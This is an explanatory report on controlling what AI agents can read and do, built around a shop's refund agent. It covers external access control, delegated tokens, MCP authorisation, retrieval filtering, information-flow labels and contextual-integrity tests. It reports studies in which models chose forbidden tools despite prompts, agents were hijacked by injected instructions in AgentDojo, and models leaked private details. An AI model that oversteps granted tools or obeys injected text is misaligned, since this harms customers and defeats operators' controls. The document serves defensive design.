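When every agent can search the same data store, agents don't have to bring facts up for others to find them. *Context Lake* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of a shop where one agent approves payments and another studies how customers browse. The second agent notices that a laptop buyer went straight to the checkout page, a weak sign of a stolen account, but records this in a system that the first can't consult in time. The first agent approves the payment, the laptop ships, and 36 hours later the real customer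 disputes the charge.

Jiang argues that agents whose decisions affect each other need a single, up-to-date shared record. Otherwise, an agent might combine a stock count from this minute with a reservation list from an hour ago, and act on a situation that never existed. The argument is logical, but the examples are invented, and Jiang works for a company that is building such a system. For simple facts like stock counts, a simpler measure is often enough, such as having the shop's order system recheck the count at the moment of sale.

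Sharing also spreads mistakes. Suppose three agents judge a claim, each is wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is then wrong only 2.8% of the time. If all three instead rely on one shared note that is wrong 10% of the time, the vote is also wrong 10% of the time, and their agreement makes the error look well supported.

*MemCo* (Liao, Liu et al., 2026) tries to limit this by giving each agent a private memory and allowing only well-supported records into a shared one. For example, a kettle's location stays private, but the procedure of filling it before heating it can be shared. A record qualifies if the lower end of the confidence interval for its success rate passes a threshold. At the usual 95% level, this lower end is 53% for a record that worked in three cases out of three and 77% for one that worked in 27 out of 30. Liao and colleagues report that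 agents completed more tasks with this method than with either isolated or fully shared memory.

The estimate assumes that the cases are independent, which becomes less true once agents share a record. If the false rule about the carrier's dates gets into the common store, every refund an agent pays because of it may count as another success for the rule. A safer count would include only cases handled by agents that hadn't read the rule.

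### Too little information or too much

The best argument for giving agents more data is that they can't make up for gaps they don't know about. They don't ask about rules they have no reason to suspect, and they don't draw out facts that only another agent has. Withholding data may also fail to keep it secret, because the agent can still infer it from related data, and then the shop loses accuracy without gaining much privacy. On this view, the shop should supply whatever is relevant to the case and limit the agent's actions instead.

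The best argument for giving agents less information is that a model can't reliably disregard what it has learned. The forecasting models kept using knowledge they had been told to ignore, and the coding agent copied answers to problems it could have solved. Giving an agent too much is also harder to correct than giving it too little, because the shop can add a missing field later but can't take back a card number that the agent has emailed to the wrong customer.

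Neither argument holds for every field. The refund agent needs the delivery date to apply the 30-day rule, but it never needs the full card number. Fields such as the customer's number of past claims are harder to judge, because they may reveal fraud but may also make the agent suspicious of someone who was only unlucky. The shop can rerun old claims with and without such a field, as Wang did with the headlines, and drop it if including it doesn't improve the decisions. It should then mark the field as withheld for every customer instead of leaving it blank, so that an agent that needs it can pass the case to staff rather than guess.

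## Access control that does not depend on the model

Once a shop has decided what its refund agent may read and do, it can state the limits in the agent's instructions or enforce them in software outside the model. The argument for the software goes like this:

1. A model's output can be wrong, and outsiders can manipulate it.
2. A rule that appears only in the context takes effect only through the model's output.
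3. So a rule that has to hold every time needs something other than the model to enforce it.

There is good evidence that models break access rules. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) gave three models 200 tasks in which the tool that best fitted the request was forbidden. With no guidance, the models chose the forbidden tool in 48% to 68.5% of tasks. With a prompt that listed the permitted tools and ruled out all others, they still chose it in 4% to 37%, depending on the model. The researchers designed these tasks to tempt the models, so the rates don't describe ordinary requests, though an attacker will also look for the most tempting request.

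A written rule works only through the model's output, because the harness runs whatever call the model returns. Adding a second model to check the calls still leaves access control dependent on a model's output, which can also be wrong, as Anthropic's test of its monitor showed.

The conclusion also assumes that the software is more reliable than the model, which isn't always true, as the open internet connection in Anthropic's tests showed. Software has the advantage of giving the same answer to the same request, however a customer words the message, so a fault that testers find and fix usually stays fixed. But it can enforce only rules that it can evaluate. The shop can easily program "No refund above £200", but it has to leave "Give customers the benefit of the doubt when the carrier has been unreliable" to the model or to staff.

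*Prompts Don't Protect* also tested a proxy, a program between the model and its tools. The proxy removed forbidden tools from the list the model received and rejected any call to them. Forbidden calls fell to zero, and the proxy added less than two milliseconds per request. The design guarantees the zero, provided the agent cannot bypass the proxy.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) explains that two principles Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 still guide this kind of design. Least privilege means a program has only the authority its job requires. Complete mediation means the system checks each access when it happens, instead of once at the start.

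The refund agent needs to read the order under discussion and pay refunds up to £200, but it doesn't need to change prices or look up strangers' orders. Yet *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) finds that agents typically have the same access to every tool, whether or not the task requires it. One reason is that a developer can write an access policy for conventional software in advance, while a general-purpose agent may have only a user who types a request and knows nothing about security. Writing a policy for the refund agent is easier because the shop knows what the job is.

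*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats the list of tools a model receives as standing authority. On this view, an agent with a refund tool in its context can issue refunds even while answering a question about opening hours. The harness could instead add the refund tool only after it has found an order that belongs to the customer.

Giving an agent too much authority is especially risky when it acts for someone who has less authority. Suppose the shop gives the agent a single account that can read all 50,000 orders. A customer asks it to confirm the delivery address on order 5520, which belongs to her former husband. The agent looks up the order, and the database returns it because the agent's account can read every order and the database cannot check which customer the agent is acting for.

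Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with the story of a compiler that had permission to write to a protected directory. A user told it to save debugging output there under the name of the system's billing file, and the compiler overwrote the billing file, using its own permission to carry out the user's request.

Having the agent act with the customer's authority instead of its own is more dependable than warning it in the prompt to be careful with addresses. The warning might help, but the agent would still have to guess who is entitled to what.

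### One request from sign-in to refund

In the kettle case, such a design could work as follows:

1. The customer signs in to the shop's website. An identity provider, the service that checks who people are, issues a token. This is a short record of which customer has signed in and when the token expires, with a digital signature that stops matching if anyone alters the record.
2. The website sends the message and the token to the harness, which exchanges the token for one with delegated authority. The new token names both the customer and the agent. It lasts 15 minutes and covers only reading that customer's orders and requesting refunds on them.
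3. The model returns a tool call to look up order 4417. The harness attaches the token and passes the request on.
4. A policy decision point, a service that rules on whether requests are permitted, receives the identity of the requester, the action, the record and the circumstances. It approves the lookup.
5. The database takes the customer number from the token and returns only rows that belong to that customer.
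6. The model returns a tool call to refund £40. The decision point checks the order's owner again, along with the £200 limit, and the payment system makes the payment only if the decision point approves.

If the model had asked for order 5520, the database would have returned nothing, whatever the customer had written. The model never receives either token. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, warns that passing tokens through a language model can disclose them in ways that are hard to detect with ordinary security tools.

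The rules at a decision point can be short. *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (HKU SPACE AI Hub, 2026), a reprint of an AWS guide, describes rules written in Cedar, AWS's policy language, that permit or forbid requests according to the requester, action, resource and context. In its insurance example, policyholders may view their own claims, but only adjusters and administrators may call the tool that summarises everyone's claims. The system refuses any request that no rule permits, so if a developer adds a tool and forgets to write a rule for it, nobody can use it.

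These access controls do not ensure that the agent makes the correct refund decision. The 30-day rule is only in the model's instructions, so the agent could still pay a late claim on the customer's own order. The shop could also enforce that limit in code, but a simple check against the carrier's date would have blocked the kettle refund, which was correct only because of the note about late parcels.

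### Roles, attributes and tasks

A shop can base permissions on the agent's role, on attributes of the people and records involved, or on the task in hand. If the customer with the kettle has placed six orders, the choice makes a large difference:

| Basis | Example rule | Orders the agent can read |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Refund agents may read orders | 50,000 |
| Attributes | The agent may read an order if it belongs to the signed-in customer | 6 |
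| Task | Until this case closes, the agent may read order 4417 and refund up to £40 | 1 |

Roles are simple to manage, but they usually take effect at sign-in and then stay the same. AWS argues that this works poorly for agents, because an agent discovers what it needs during a conversation and may need different permissions for each action.

Access rules based on attributes can adapt to each request. Greg Laws, an engineering leader at Cisco, recommends basing these rules on a salesperson's territory, the sensitivity of the data, the requester's location and the purpose of the request, as well as the requester's role. The rules depend on accurate records, because if an order lists the wrong owner, the wrong customer gets access to it.

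Permissions for a single task are the narrowest, but something has to identify the task. If the system grants access to order 5520 because the model decided that the customer's message was about that order, the permission still depends on the model's output. The shop can avoid this by having the customer pick the order from a list on the website before the conversation starts.

### AWS's design for delegated access

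In August 2026, AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* set out a full design in which the agent is "an orchestrator, not a gatekeeper". Sales and Finance staff use the same agent, but Sales may read contracts and pricing while Finance may read invoices and payment records. Signing in adds the employee's department to a signed token. The agent then draws on three sources, each with its own form of control:

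- **A customer database.** The agent's own account can't read it. For each request, the agent exchanges the employee's token for credentials that last 15 minutes and open only that department's records. Because the department comes from the signed token, a hijacked agent can't change it.
- **Salesforce, an outside service for customer records.** AWS's identity service exchanges the employee's identity for a Salesforce token in the employee's name. Salesforce then applies its own sharing rules, so the agent's query needs no filter.
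- **A document store.** The agent's code adds a filter to each search, such as "department equals Sales".

AWS points out that the filter on the document store is weaker than the other two controls, because the agent's application adds it to searches and AWS's permission system can't check whether a search includes it. For stricter isolation, AWS suggests a separate document store for each department.

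Still, the filter is much stronger than a written instruction. In AWS's example, ordinary code copies the department from the token, so a persuasive message to the model doesn't change it. A bug in that code could change it, as could an attacker who gets the agent to run their own code.

AWS says that prompt manipulation cannot get past the boundaries it describes. That may well be true, but a hijacked agent can still misuse anything inside them. For example, an agent working for one salesperson can reach all of the Sales department's part of the database. The post presents a reference design without test results, so it doesn't show how well such a system withstands attack.

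### Filtering before or after a document search

A search by meaning ranks documents by how closely they match a query, and the best matches may include some that the user is not allowed to read. If a search returns ten documents and seven are forbidden, filtering them out afterwards leaves three, whereas a search limited to permitted documents from the start returns ten.

A system that filters afterwards can compensate by fetching extra documents. To end up with $k$ results, it fetches $\alpha k$ and discards the forbidden ones. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) gives the exact condition for falling short, where $h$ is the forbidden share of what the search fetched:

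$$h > 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

If 70% of the documents are forbidden, the system has to fetch 34 to keep ten. At 95%, it has to fetch 200. The forbidden share varies by query, so a system that fetches enough on average can still fail badly on some subjects. If an employee outside the personnel department asks about redundancies, nearly all the best matches may be forbidden.

*Securing the Agent* (2026) tested filtering out forbidden text after the search. No forbidden text got through, but recall, the share of relevant passages that appeared in the top five results, fell from 100% in a store of 100 passages to 0.2% in a store of 50,000. Databases that apply the filter during the search avoid this loss. With no access check, 52% of queries returned another organisation's text, though the researchers used artificial data in which different organisations' passages were nearly alike.

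Filtering after the search is also weaker protection. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the easiest method to build but insufficient alone, because the store has already returned the forbidden text and only one check keeps it from the model. It is useful as a second check because it can consult the current list of permissions, whereas labels inside a search index may be out of date. If an employee changed departments this morning, the index may still reflect yesterday's access. The paper's design therefore filters during the search, checks again afterwards, and keeps the most sensitive documents in a separate store.

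Any method that builds access permissions into the index is hard to update when those permissions change, because a new policy may require relabeling every passage. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) speeds up permitted searches by grouping documents by who may read them, but leaves handling withdrawn permissions to future work.

The survey *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) reports a test in which rules inside the database cut leaks between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. If both figures come from 1,000 queries, the difference is only two leaks, which could be chance. A better reason to trust such rules is that the database can't return a row they exclude unless the rule or the label is wrong. Labels often are wrong, and the survey found that some other retrieval defences remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of document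 labels were corrupt. It also describes filters that judge confidentiality from a query's content, and their detection rate fell to 74.35% when users left out the project's name.

### What rankings and refusals reveal

A filter that never returns a forbidden document can still give information away. An employee who searches for "factory closure" and gets three results instead of the usual ten can guess that hidden documents match.

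Relevance scores can also reveal information about documents a user isn't allowed to see. Many keyword searches give each word a weight of roughly $\ln(N/n)$, where $N$ is the number of documents in the store and $n$ is the number that contain the word. Among 1,000 documents, a word that appears in ten has a weight of 4.6, and one that appears in 100 has a weight of 2.3. If a user can find only ten documents with a word but works out from the scores that its weight is 2.3, they learn that about 90 hidden documents also contain it. Counting only the documents a user is allowed to see removes this leak, but requires separate counts for each group of users.

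Refusals have a similar problem. If the shop's database returns "access denied" for order 5520 and "no such order" for order 9999, a customer can find out which order numbers are real by trying them. Returning the same message in both cases hides which numbers are real, but then the agent can't tell whether an access rule blocked its request or something went wrong.

### The Model Context Protocol's rules

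Many agents connect to tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. The protocol's current rules, set out in *Authorization* (2026), state that a refusal for lack of permission should name the missing permission. This reveals a little about the system, but it lets the agent's software ask the user for exactly what it needs.

The rules date from 28 July 2026, and following them is optional. Servers that follow them use OAuth, the standard behind most "allow this app to access your account" screens. Each token is valid for only one server. A server must reject tokens meant for other servers and must not pass on the tokens it receives. If the shop's order server were compromised, an attacker shouldn't be able to use its customers' tokens on the payment server. Model Context Protocol (2026) adds that this protection depends on whether the service that issues the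 tokens supports restricting them to one server.

Under MCP, the agent's software should request as few permissions as possible at first and more when a task requires them. Each new request includes the earlier permissions so that the agent doesn't lose access it still needs. The agent's authority therefore tends to grow over a long task. A permission can also be broad. One of MCP's examples, "files:read", doesn't specify which files, so the server has to decide which ones the agent may read.

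An earlier revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), describes a confused deputy within MCP itself. Some servers connect many agents to an outside service under one shared registration. When a user approves the connection, the outside service leaves a cookie in their browser. An attacker can register a client with the server and send the user a link. If the user opens it, the outside service finds the cookie and skips its consent screen, and the attacker receives a code that gives access to the user's account. MCP therefore requires such servers to ask for the user's consent to each client separately.

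In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, Tabata (2026) counts six authorisation changes in the July revision and argues that none introduces a fundamentally new concept. Agents bring together more servers and organisations than most earlier software did, so it is more important to check who issued a token and for whom.

These rules also apply only to calls that go through MCP. AWS notes in its guidance on the protocol that an agent with command-line access can bypass the MCP server and call AWS services directly. In that case the only limits are the permissions attached to the agent's credentials.

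### Standards for agent identity

Standards bodies are mostly adapting existing rules for agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked industry for advice in February 2026. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to apply least privilege to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment. They also ask whether a user who is allowed to read several records separately should be allowed to read an agent's answer that combines them. The planned project excludes systems that only retrieve documents for a model to use in its answers, so it may not answer the questions about search.

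The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In November 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, offered a summary of the responses on its project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and was still inviting comments. It had not yet published its planned practical guide.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes using existing standards instead of inventing a new protocol. The draft has been adopted by a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Other proposals have not got as far. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) combines several OAuth extensions so that a system can record the user's consent and follow authority from one agent to the next.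 *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025) would have added a field to identify the agent in each request for authority, but the draft expired in February 2026.

NIST's *Back to the Future* describes other standards that would make the refund agent's permissions more precise. With Rich Authorization Requests, the agent can request permission as specific as one refund on one order. Transaction Tokens are meant to carry authority along a chain of agents and reduce it at each step. AuthZEN gives programs a common way to ask a policy decision point whether an action is allowed.

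### How access control goes wrong in practice

Many organisations give agents far too much access, usually because it is quicker. NIST reports that people commonly give agents their own login details, which makes it hard to tell afterwards whether the person or the agent did something. Dominik Angerer, who runs the software company Storyblok, says in IT Brew's *AI agent data access has risk potential* that most people he knows log in as themselves, and the agent gets the same rights. AWS adds that developers often give agents their own administrator roles, which were designed for people who would think before deleting anything. An agent may also start with read-only access and gain permission to write and delete as developers add tools, and often nobody removes the permissions it no longer uses.

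Narrow permissions given to separate agents can combine into broad ones. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) studies how this happens across an organisation. If one of the shop's agents can read complaints and another can email outside companies, the two together can send complaints to outsiders, although neither could alone.

Narrow permissions also block some legitimate requests. If a customer's daughter writes from her own account about her mother's kettle, the agent can't see the order. In AWS's example, a salesperson couldn't use the agent to check for unpaid invoices before offering a discount, because invoices belong to Finance. Tests of access software tend to miss this kind of failure. *Securing the Agent* reports no errors across 48 combinations of users and resources, but such a test checks whether the software applied the policy as written, not whether the policy stops people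 from doing their jobs.

The usual remedy for a blocked task is to ask a person for approval. NIST warns that frequent requests train people to click "allow" without reading, and compares this to an attack in which thieves send so many login prompts that the victim eventually accepts one. It gives no figures for how often people do this with agents. As one alternative, it mentions having the person approve a plan for the whole task in advance.

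Access rules also become inconsistent when an organisation keeps several copies of the same data. Laws gives the example of a sales system in which staff may see only the accounts in their own territory. The company copies the accounts to an analytics database with looser rules, then connects a dashboard to that database through a login that can read everything. Anyone with a link to the dashboard can then see every territory, although no team was reckless. If each of seven copies independently had a 95% chance of enforcing the rule correctly, the chance that all seven did would be only about 70%.

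A person might never come across the one copy with the wrong rule, but an agent that searches several sources will use whichever one responds, so it can find the gap without trying to evade the rule. Laws recommends that every system consult the same decision point instead of keeping its own version of the rule. His article appears on the website of PromptQL, whose parent company's software he uses for this at Cisco. The drawback is that a mistake in the shared rule affects every system at once. The agent's own notes are another copy, which raises the question of what happens to data after an agent has read it.

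### The case for broad access

There are some good arguments for giving an agent more access than any one task needs. Nobody can list in advance every record an agent might need, and an agent that lacks a fact often has no cue to request it. Some facts are also visible only across customers. Detecting that five accounts have claimed for the same parcel, for example, requires reading all five. And if each new need requires approval, staff may start approving everything, which gives the agent broad access and the shop a false sense of control.

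If there is a 1% chance each year that someone hijacks the refund agent and copies every order it can read, and each exposed order costs £20, then giving the agent access to all 50,000 orders carries a rough expected loss of £10,000 a year. Broad access would seem worth the risk if it saved £15,000 a year in staff time.

The 1% is the least certain number in that sum because nobody has a long record of such attacks. If it were 2%, broad access would lose money. AWS advises organisations to assume that an agent could use any permission it has, and to grant permissions based on how much damage they could accept. Agents can also make thousands of calls in seconds, so staff may notice the problem only after the orders are gone. Much of the harm would fall on customers, who get little of the £15,000.

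The shop can often get the benefit without giving the agent the data. A separate fraud service could read every account and send the agent only a flag on the current claim. That service would itself be a deputy with broad rights, so it should handle no other requests. It would still be much harder to confuse than a language model, because it wouldn't take instructions from a customer's message.

Broad access is easier to defend where the data isn't private. AWS accepts that an agent can use an account with wide access when the data belongs to the whole organisation rather than to individual users. The refund agent could reasonably read every product manual and every notice about carrier delays. But it shouldn't be able to edit them, because a false delay notice could lead it to pay hundreds of late claims, each within its £200 limit.

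## Tracking information after an agent has read it

Access controls determine whether a record reaches the refund agent, but they don't limit what the agent does with it afterwards. The agent may repeat a customer's address to someone else who writes in about the same parcel. It may use information for a new purpose, such as by mentioning in a marketing message a hospital stay that a customer disclosed only to explain a late return. It may also let an email from a stranger influence a payment.

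*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls access control a "gate" because it only allows or denies access when the agent requests a resource. Information-flow control instead labels data, updates the labels as the data moves, and checks them before the agent acts.

### Confidentiality and integrity

Confidentiality is about where information may go, and integrity is about which information may influence a decision. An agent can show a stranger's product review to anyone, but the review shouldn't trigger a payment. A customer's order record is reliable enough to base a payment on, but the agent shouldn't show it to strangers.

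A provenance label can record both properties. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, write the label as a pair $(R, I)$, where $R$ is the set of people who may read the data and $I$ is either trusted or untrusted. When the agent combines two sources, the label of the result is

$$(R_1, I_1) \sqcup (R_2, I_2) = (R_1 \cap R_2,\ I_1 \sqcup I_2)$$

When an agent combines two sources, only people who may read both may read the result, and the result is trusted only if both sources are. If Ann, Bob and Cem may read one document and Bob, Cem and Dee may read another, only Bob and Cem may read a summary of the two.

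It is hard to know which parts of a context influenced a model's output, so the harness gives the output the combined label of the whole context. Once the context includes a single untrusted email, the harness therefore labels everything the model writes afterwards as untrusted.

The harness then checks each tool call against two rules. A consequential action, such as a payment, must be based only on trusted data. A message may go only to people who are allowed to read everything it draws on.

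### A private record and an unverified email

Suppose the shop receives an email from an address it has never verified. The sender claims to be the customer on order 4417, says the kettle arrived on 5 March, and asks for a refund and a copy of the delivery details. The agent reads the email and the order record.

| Information | Who may read it | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Order 4417 | The customer and staff | Trusted |
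| The email | Its sender and staff | Untrusted |
| Anything the agent writes from both | Staff | Untrusted |

The harness blocks the refund because untrusted text may have influenced it. It also blocks a reply containing the delivery details, because the sender isn't permitted to read them. The agent can still pass the case to staff.

If the sender signs in and turns out to be the customer, she is allowed to read both sources, so the agent can reply to her. But signing in doesn't prove that the kettle arrived on 5 March, so the email remains untrusted as a basis for payment.

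Two kinds of controlled exception can handle such cases. Endorsement lets the system treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose, for example after a staff member has checked a photograph of the carrier's card. Declassification allows a specific release of confidential data. Both put the decision outside the model, but each exception also creates a chance for human error.

### Planning without reading the email

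A customer service agent isn't much use if it can't act after reading an email. Several designs let an agent act on such emails by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. In 2023, Simon Willison proposed the "dual LLM" pattern, in which one model has tools but never receives untrusted text, and a second model reads that text but has no tools.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, has the planning model write its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. As *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains, a layer outside the model then checks each tool call according to where its data came from. FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, plans one step at a time and hides only data that would make the context's label more restrictive. It could handle the email like this:

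1. The harness fetches the email, stores the text under the name "email_1", and gives the planning model only that name.
2. The planning model has a second model, which has no tools, check whether email_1 disputes the delivery date. The harness forces the answer to be yes or no.
3. The shop's policy lets the planning model read the answer, because a single yes or no leaves almost no room for hidden instructions.
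4. The answer is yes, so the planning model searches for notes on carrier errors and finds the one about 2 March.
5. The planning model requests a £40 refund to the card on the order. The harness checks the labels and makes the payment.

The email can prompt a search, but it can't determine the amount or the card. The refund also requires a trusted note. If the agent wrote the note from an earlier customer's unverified claim, the note should carry an untrusted label, and the harness should block the payment until staff have confirmed the delay.

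FIDES assumes that the user's messages are trusted. This suits a personal assistant, whose user is also the person it serves. A shop can't assume this about a customer who wants a refund. It would have to treat only its own instructions as trusted, and take the customer's request through a form that lets her choose an order and a reason from fixed lists.

### What these designs guarantee and what they cost

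Costa and colleagues prove that label checks can enforce explicit secrecy, meaning that confidential data never passes directly to someone who isn't allowed to read it. Explicit secrecy doesn't stop people from inferring things from the agent's choices, such as guessing that there is a fraud investigation because a case went to staff. Preventing such guesses would mean barring the agent, once it had read anything confidential, from nearly every action an outsider could observe.

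The guarantee also depends on correct labels and suitable rules for each tool, and it doesn't ensure that the agent makes good decisions. In one test, an agent had to change a bank password if it found a suspicious transaction. It changed the password because one amount was large, without reading the transaction's description. This broke no rule because the agent had used only trusted fields.

The tests used AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, with attacks hidden in the data the agent reads. The results with GPT-4o were:

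| Design | Successful attacks | Tasks completed when not under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES without label checks | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 50% |

The completion rates are simple averages across the four task areas, and the attack counts exclude cases that the researchers judged AgentDojo had scored wrongly. Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES's completion rate is about 8 percentage points higher than that of an ordinary agent under the same checks. They also call the loss compared with unprotected systems modest, but a drop from 84% to 50% seems large.

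Some of the loss comes from GPT-4o, which often mixed up the names of stored items or made unnecessary calls. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's advantage over the ordinary agent under the same checks grew to 16 points. Both models are now old, so current ones would probably lose less. Other failures are deliberate, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the checks are meant to prevent. A better model can't solve this, because someone has to decide which files the agent may obey.

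Two papers keep the labels but loosen some restrictions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes rules that let a tool send data out if either the context is trusted or every recipient is allowed to read the data. An agent that has read only trusted text may therefore send confidential data to a new recipient, on the assumption that its user intended this. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets the second model use tools as well, but restricts its tool calls once it has read untrusted data.

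Another approach is to make the labels less sweeping. Costa and colleagues mention a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that searches for a smaller part of the context that produces a similar answer, then generates the answer again from that part alone. The new answer needs only that part's label. This method resembles leave-one-out testing, except that the system removes the other text before producing the final answer.

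Labels also miss sensitive data that nobody labelled. In Help Net Security's *What to do first when you get 90 days to secure AI*, Kelly Herrell, who runs the security company Nol8, gives the example of a support ticket with a working password pasted into it. He argues that software should inspect the content of data and ignore its label, and his company sells software that does this. Inspection could catch the password, but it wouldn't show whether a recipient is entitled to see an ordinary delivery address. The shop therefore has reason to use both methods.

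### Contextual integrity

A list of permitted readers can't prevent those readers from misusing the information. In the hospital example, the shop's staff are allowed to know why the customer returned the kettle late, and the marketing message goes to the customer herself. The message is still improper because she mentioned her hospital stay only to explain the late return.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting it came from. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) lists five features that describe a flow: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes. Changing any one of them can make a proper flow improper.

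People seldom write these norms down, so many assistants rely on the model to judge them. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models do this. The researchers created ten fictional people with an average of 147 personal details each, and about 46 tasks per person, such as applying for a loan or writing to a landlord. GPT-5 judged which details each task required and which would be improper to share, from the viewpoints of three types of people with different attitudes to privacy. The researchers counted only the details on which all three agreed. Each model wrote five messages per task with all the person's details in its context.

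| Model | Details improperly revealed at least once | Necessary details shared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

In one message, a model told a landlord that the user's nursing licence was suspended. Models often chose the right subject but included too much detail, such as financial information that a financial aid office did not need.

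The figures in the first column show the share of details revealed at least once, so the chance of a leak in a typical message was much lower than 69%. On average, each detail was improper to share in about 26 tasks, so with five messages per task the model had about 130 chances to reveal it. If the chance were the same every time, a leak rate of 0.9% per message would reveal 69% of the details at least once. In practice some details leak more readily than others, so the average rate is probably higher. With one message per task, GPT-5's figure rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. An assistant that leaks almost nothing in a brief trial could therefore reveal much more over longer use.

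Instructing GPT-5 to protect privacy reduced leaks, but the model also shared fewer of the necessary details. Written reasoning helped more in a test with Qwen-3 30B, where it reduced leaks with almost no loss of necessary information.

One weakness of CIMemories is that GPT-5 was tested against a standard it had helped set. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) also points out that many of the memories make sense only together, and that a large share of the released labels are empty. Mireshghallah and colleagues deliberately left ambiguous cases unlabelled, which may explain some of the empty labels, but they still make the results harder to reproduce.

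### Later tests of contextual integrity

Fu and colleagues tested nine models as workplace agents in 125 scenarios. In one, a data scientist asks an agent to email her department head for more computing budget. The agent finds the usage figures it needs, but also records of time spent playing video games while the system was down. Each scenario has four items the agent should share and four it shouldn't. Depending on the model, agents shared at least one forbidden item in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases. GPT-5 did so in 27.8%, while sharing 93.0% of the necessary items. Leaks were more common in messages to superiors than to junior staff. Models that shared more of the necessary items also tended to leak more.

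*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) found that an agent can complete tasks while leaking much less information than other agents do. The study tested 15 agents on 117 everyday requests involving calendars, chats and shopping lists, with no attacker present. Claude Opus 4.7 included all the required information in 81.2% of scenarios and leaked something in 13.7%. Qwen 3.6-Max included all the required information in 82.1% but leaked something in 97.4%.

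The average leak rate across all the agents was 67.9%. This is a poor guide to leak rates in ordinary use, because Goel and Gurevych had searched for scenarios that made other models leak. They use the rates to rank the agents. Three simple countermeasures cut leaks by 33 to 36 percentage points among agents that attempted the task, and led those agents to share more of the required information.

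Training can make an agent more or less likely to disclose private information improperly. In *LLMs and Contextual Integrity*, Schneier (2026) reprints the abstract of a study that used reinforcement learning on only 700 invented examples. The trained models made substantially fewer improper disclosures without doing worse at their tasks, and the improvement carried over to a separate privacy test. But *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that a model trained further to be helpful may start revealing private memories unprompted, for example by mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

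These tests depend on the model's judgement, and even the best results include some leaks. A shop can use labels to enforce the norms it can write down, such as "health details are only for processing the return", and rely on the model's judgement only for the rest.

### When a memory outlives its permission

Suppose a member of the shop's fraud team asks the agent to summarise an investigation file on a customer, and the agent saves the summary in its memory. A week later she moves to another department and loses access to the file. If she asks about the customer again, the agent may retrieve the summary and tell her what was in the file.

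Laws points out that an agent's memory usually has no access rules or deletion date. He warns that an agent that can no longer get an answer from the original source may find it in memory instead, and present it with the same confidence as current data. The shop has several possible remedies:

| Remedy | Effect on the saved summary | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited labels | The summary has the same restrictions as the file | The agent may not have recorded every source |
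| A separate store for each user | Other people's sessions can't retrieve the summary | The employee who lost access still can |
| Expiry | The summary disappears after a set time | It remains readable until then |
| A new check at each recall | The harness checks her current access to the file and withholds the summary | The summary must still be linked to the file |
| Deleting everything derived from the file | The summary is deleted when the file is | Useful memories may be deleted too |

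Inherited labels and checks at recall work best together. A label that lists permitted readers by name can go out of date, as labels in a search index can. If the label points to the file's current access rule instead, the harness can apply any change to that rule at the next recall.

Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, combines the two for an assistant that talks with several people. Each memory has an audience $A$, made up of the people present when the assistant learned it. A summary gets the overlap of its sources' audiences. Before every model call, the harness admits a memory only if the people now present, $V$, all belong to that audience:

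$$V \subseteq A$$

If the system can't identify everyone present, it gives the agent only public memories. Suppose a customer and her daughter discuss the kettle with the shop's agent in a shared chat, and the customer later writes to it alone. When the daughter next contacts the agent, it can recall the shared chat but not her mother's private message. If each person had a separate memory store, the agent might not be able to recall either.

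Liu tested this on 10,000 simulated histories. With the restricted search, no forbidden memory entered any of 200,000 contexts, while ordinary search put forbidden memories in 82% of its contexts. The absence of forbidden memories is expected, because the design excludes them as long as the system identifies people correctly, records sources and checks every route into the context. Restricting the search also made it more useful. The share of relevant, permitted memories among the top five results was 30 percentage points higher than with ordinary search, because facts about other people no longer took up places. The histories included many similar facts about different people, which probably made this advantage larger.

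Strict inheritance can also block harmless information. If the agent learned about the late parcels of 2 March from another customer's private case, only that customer and staff may see the note. The harness would then keep the note out of the kettle conversation, and the agent wouldn't pay the refund. Liu's system lets someone explicitly extend a memory's audience, so staff could remove the other customer's details and release the fact about the carrier.

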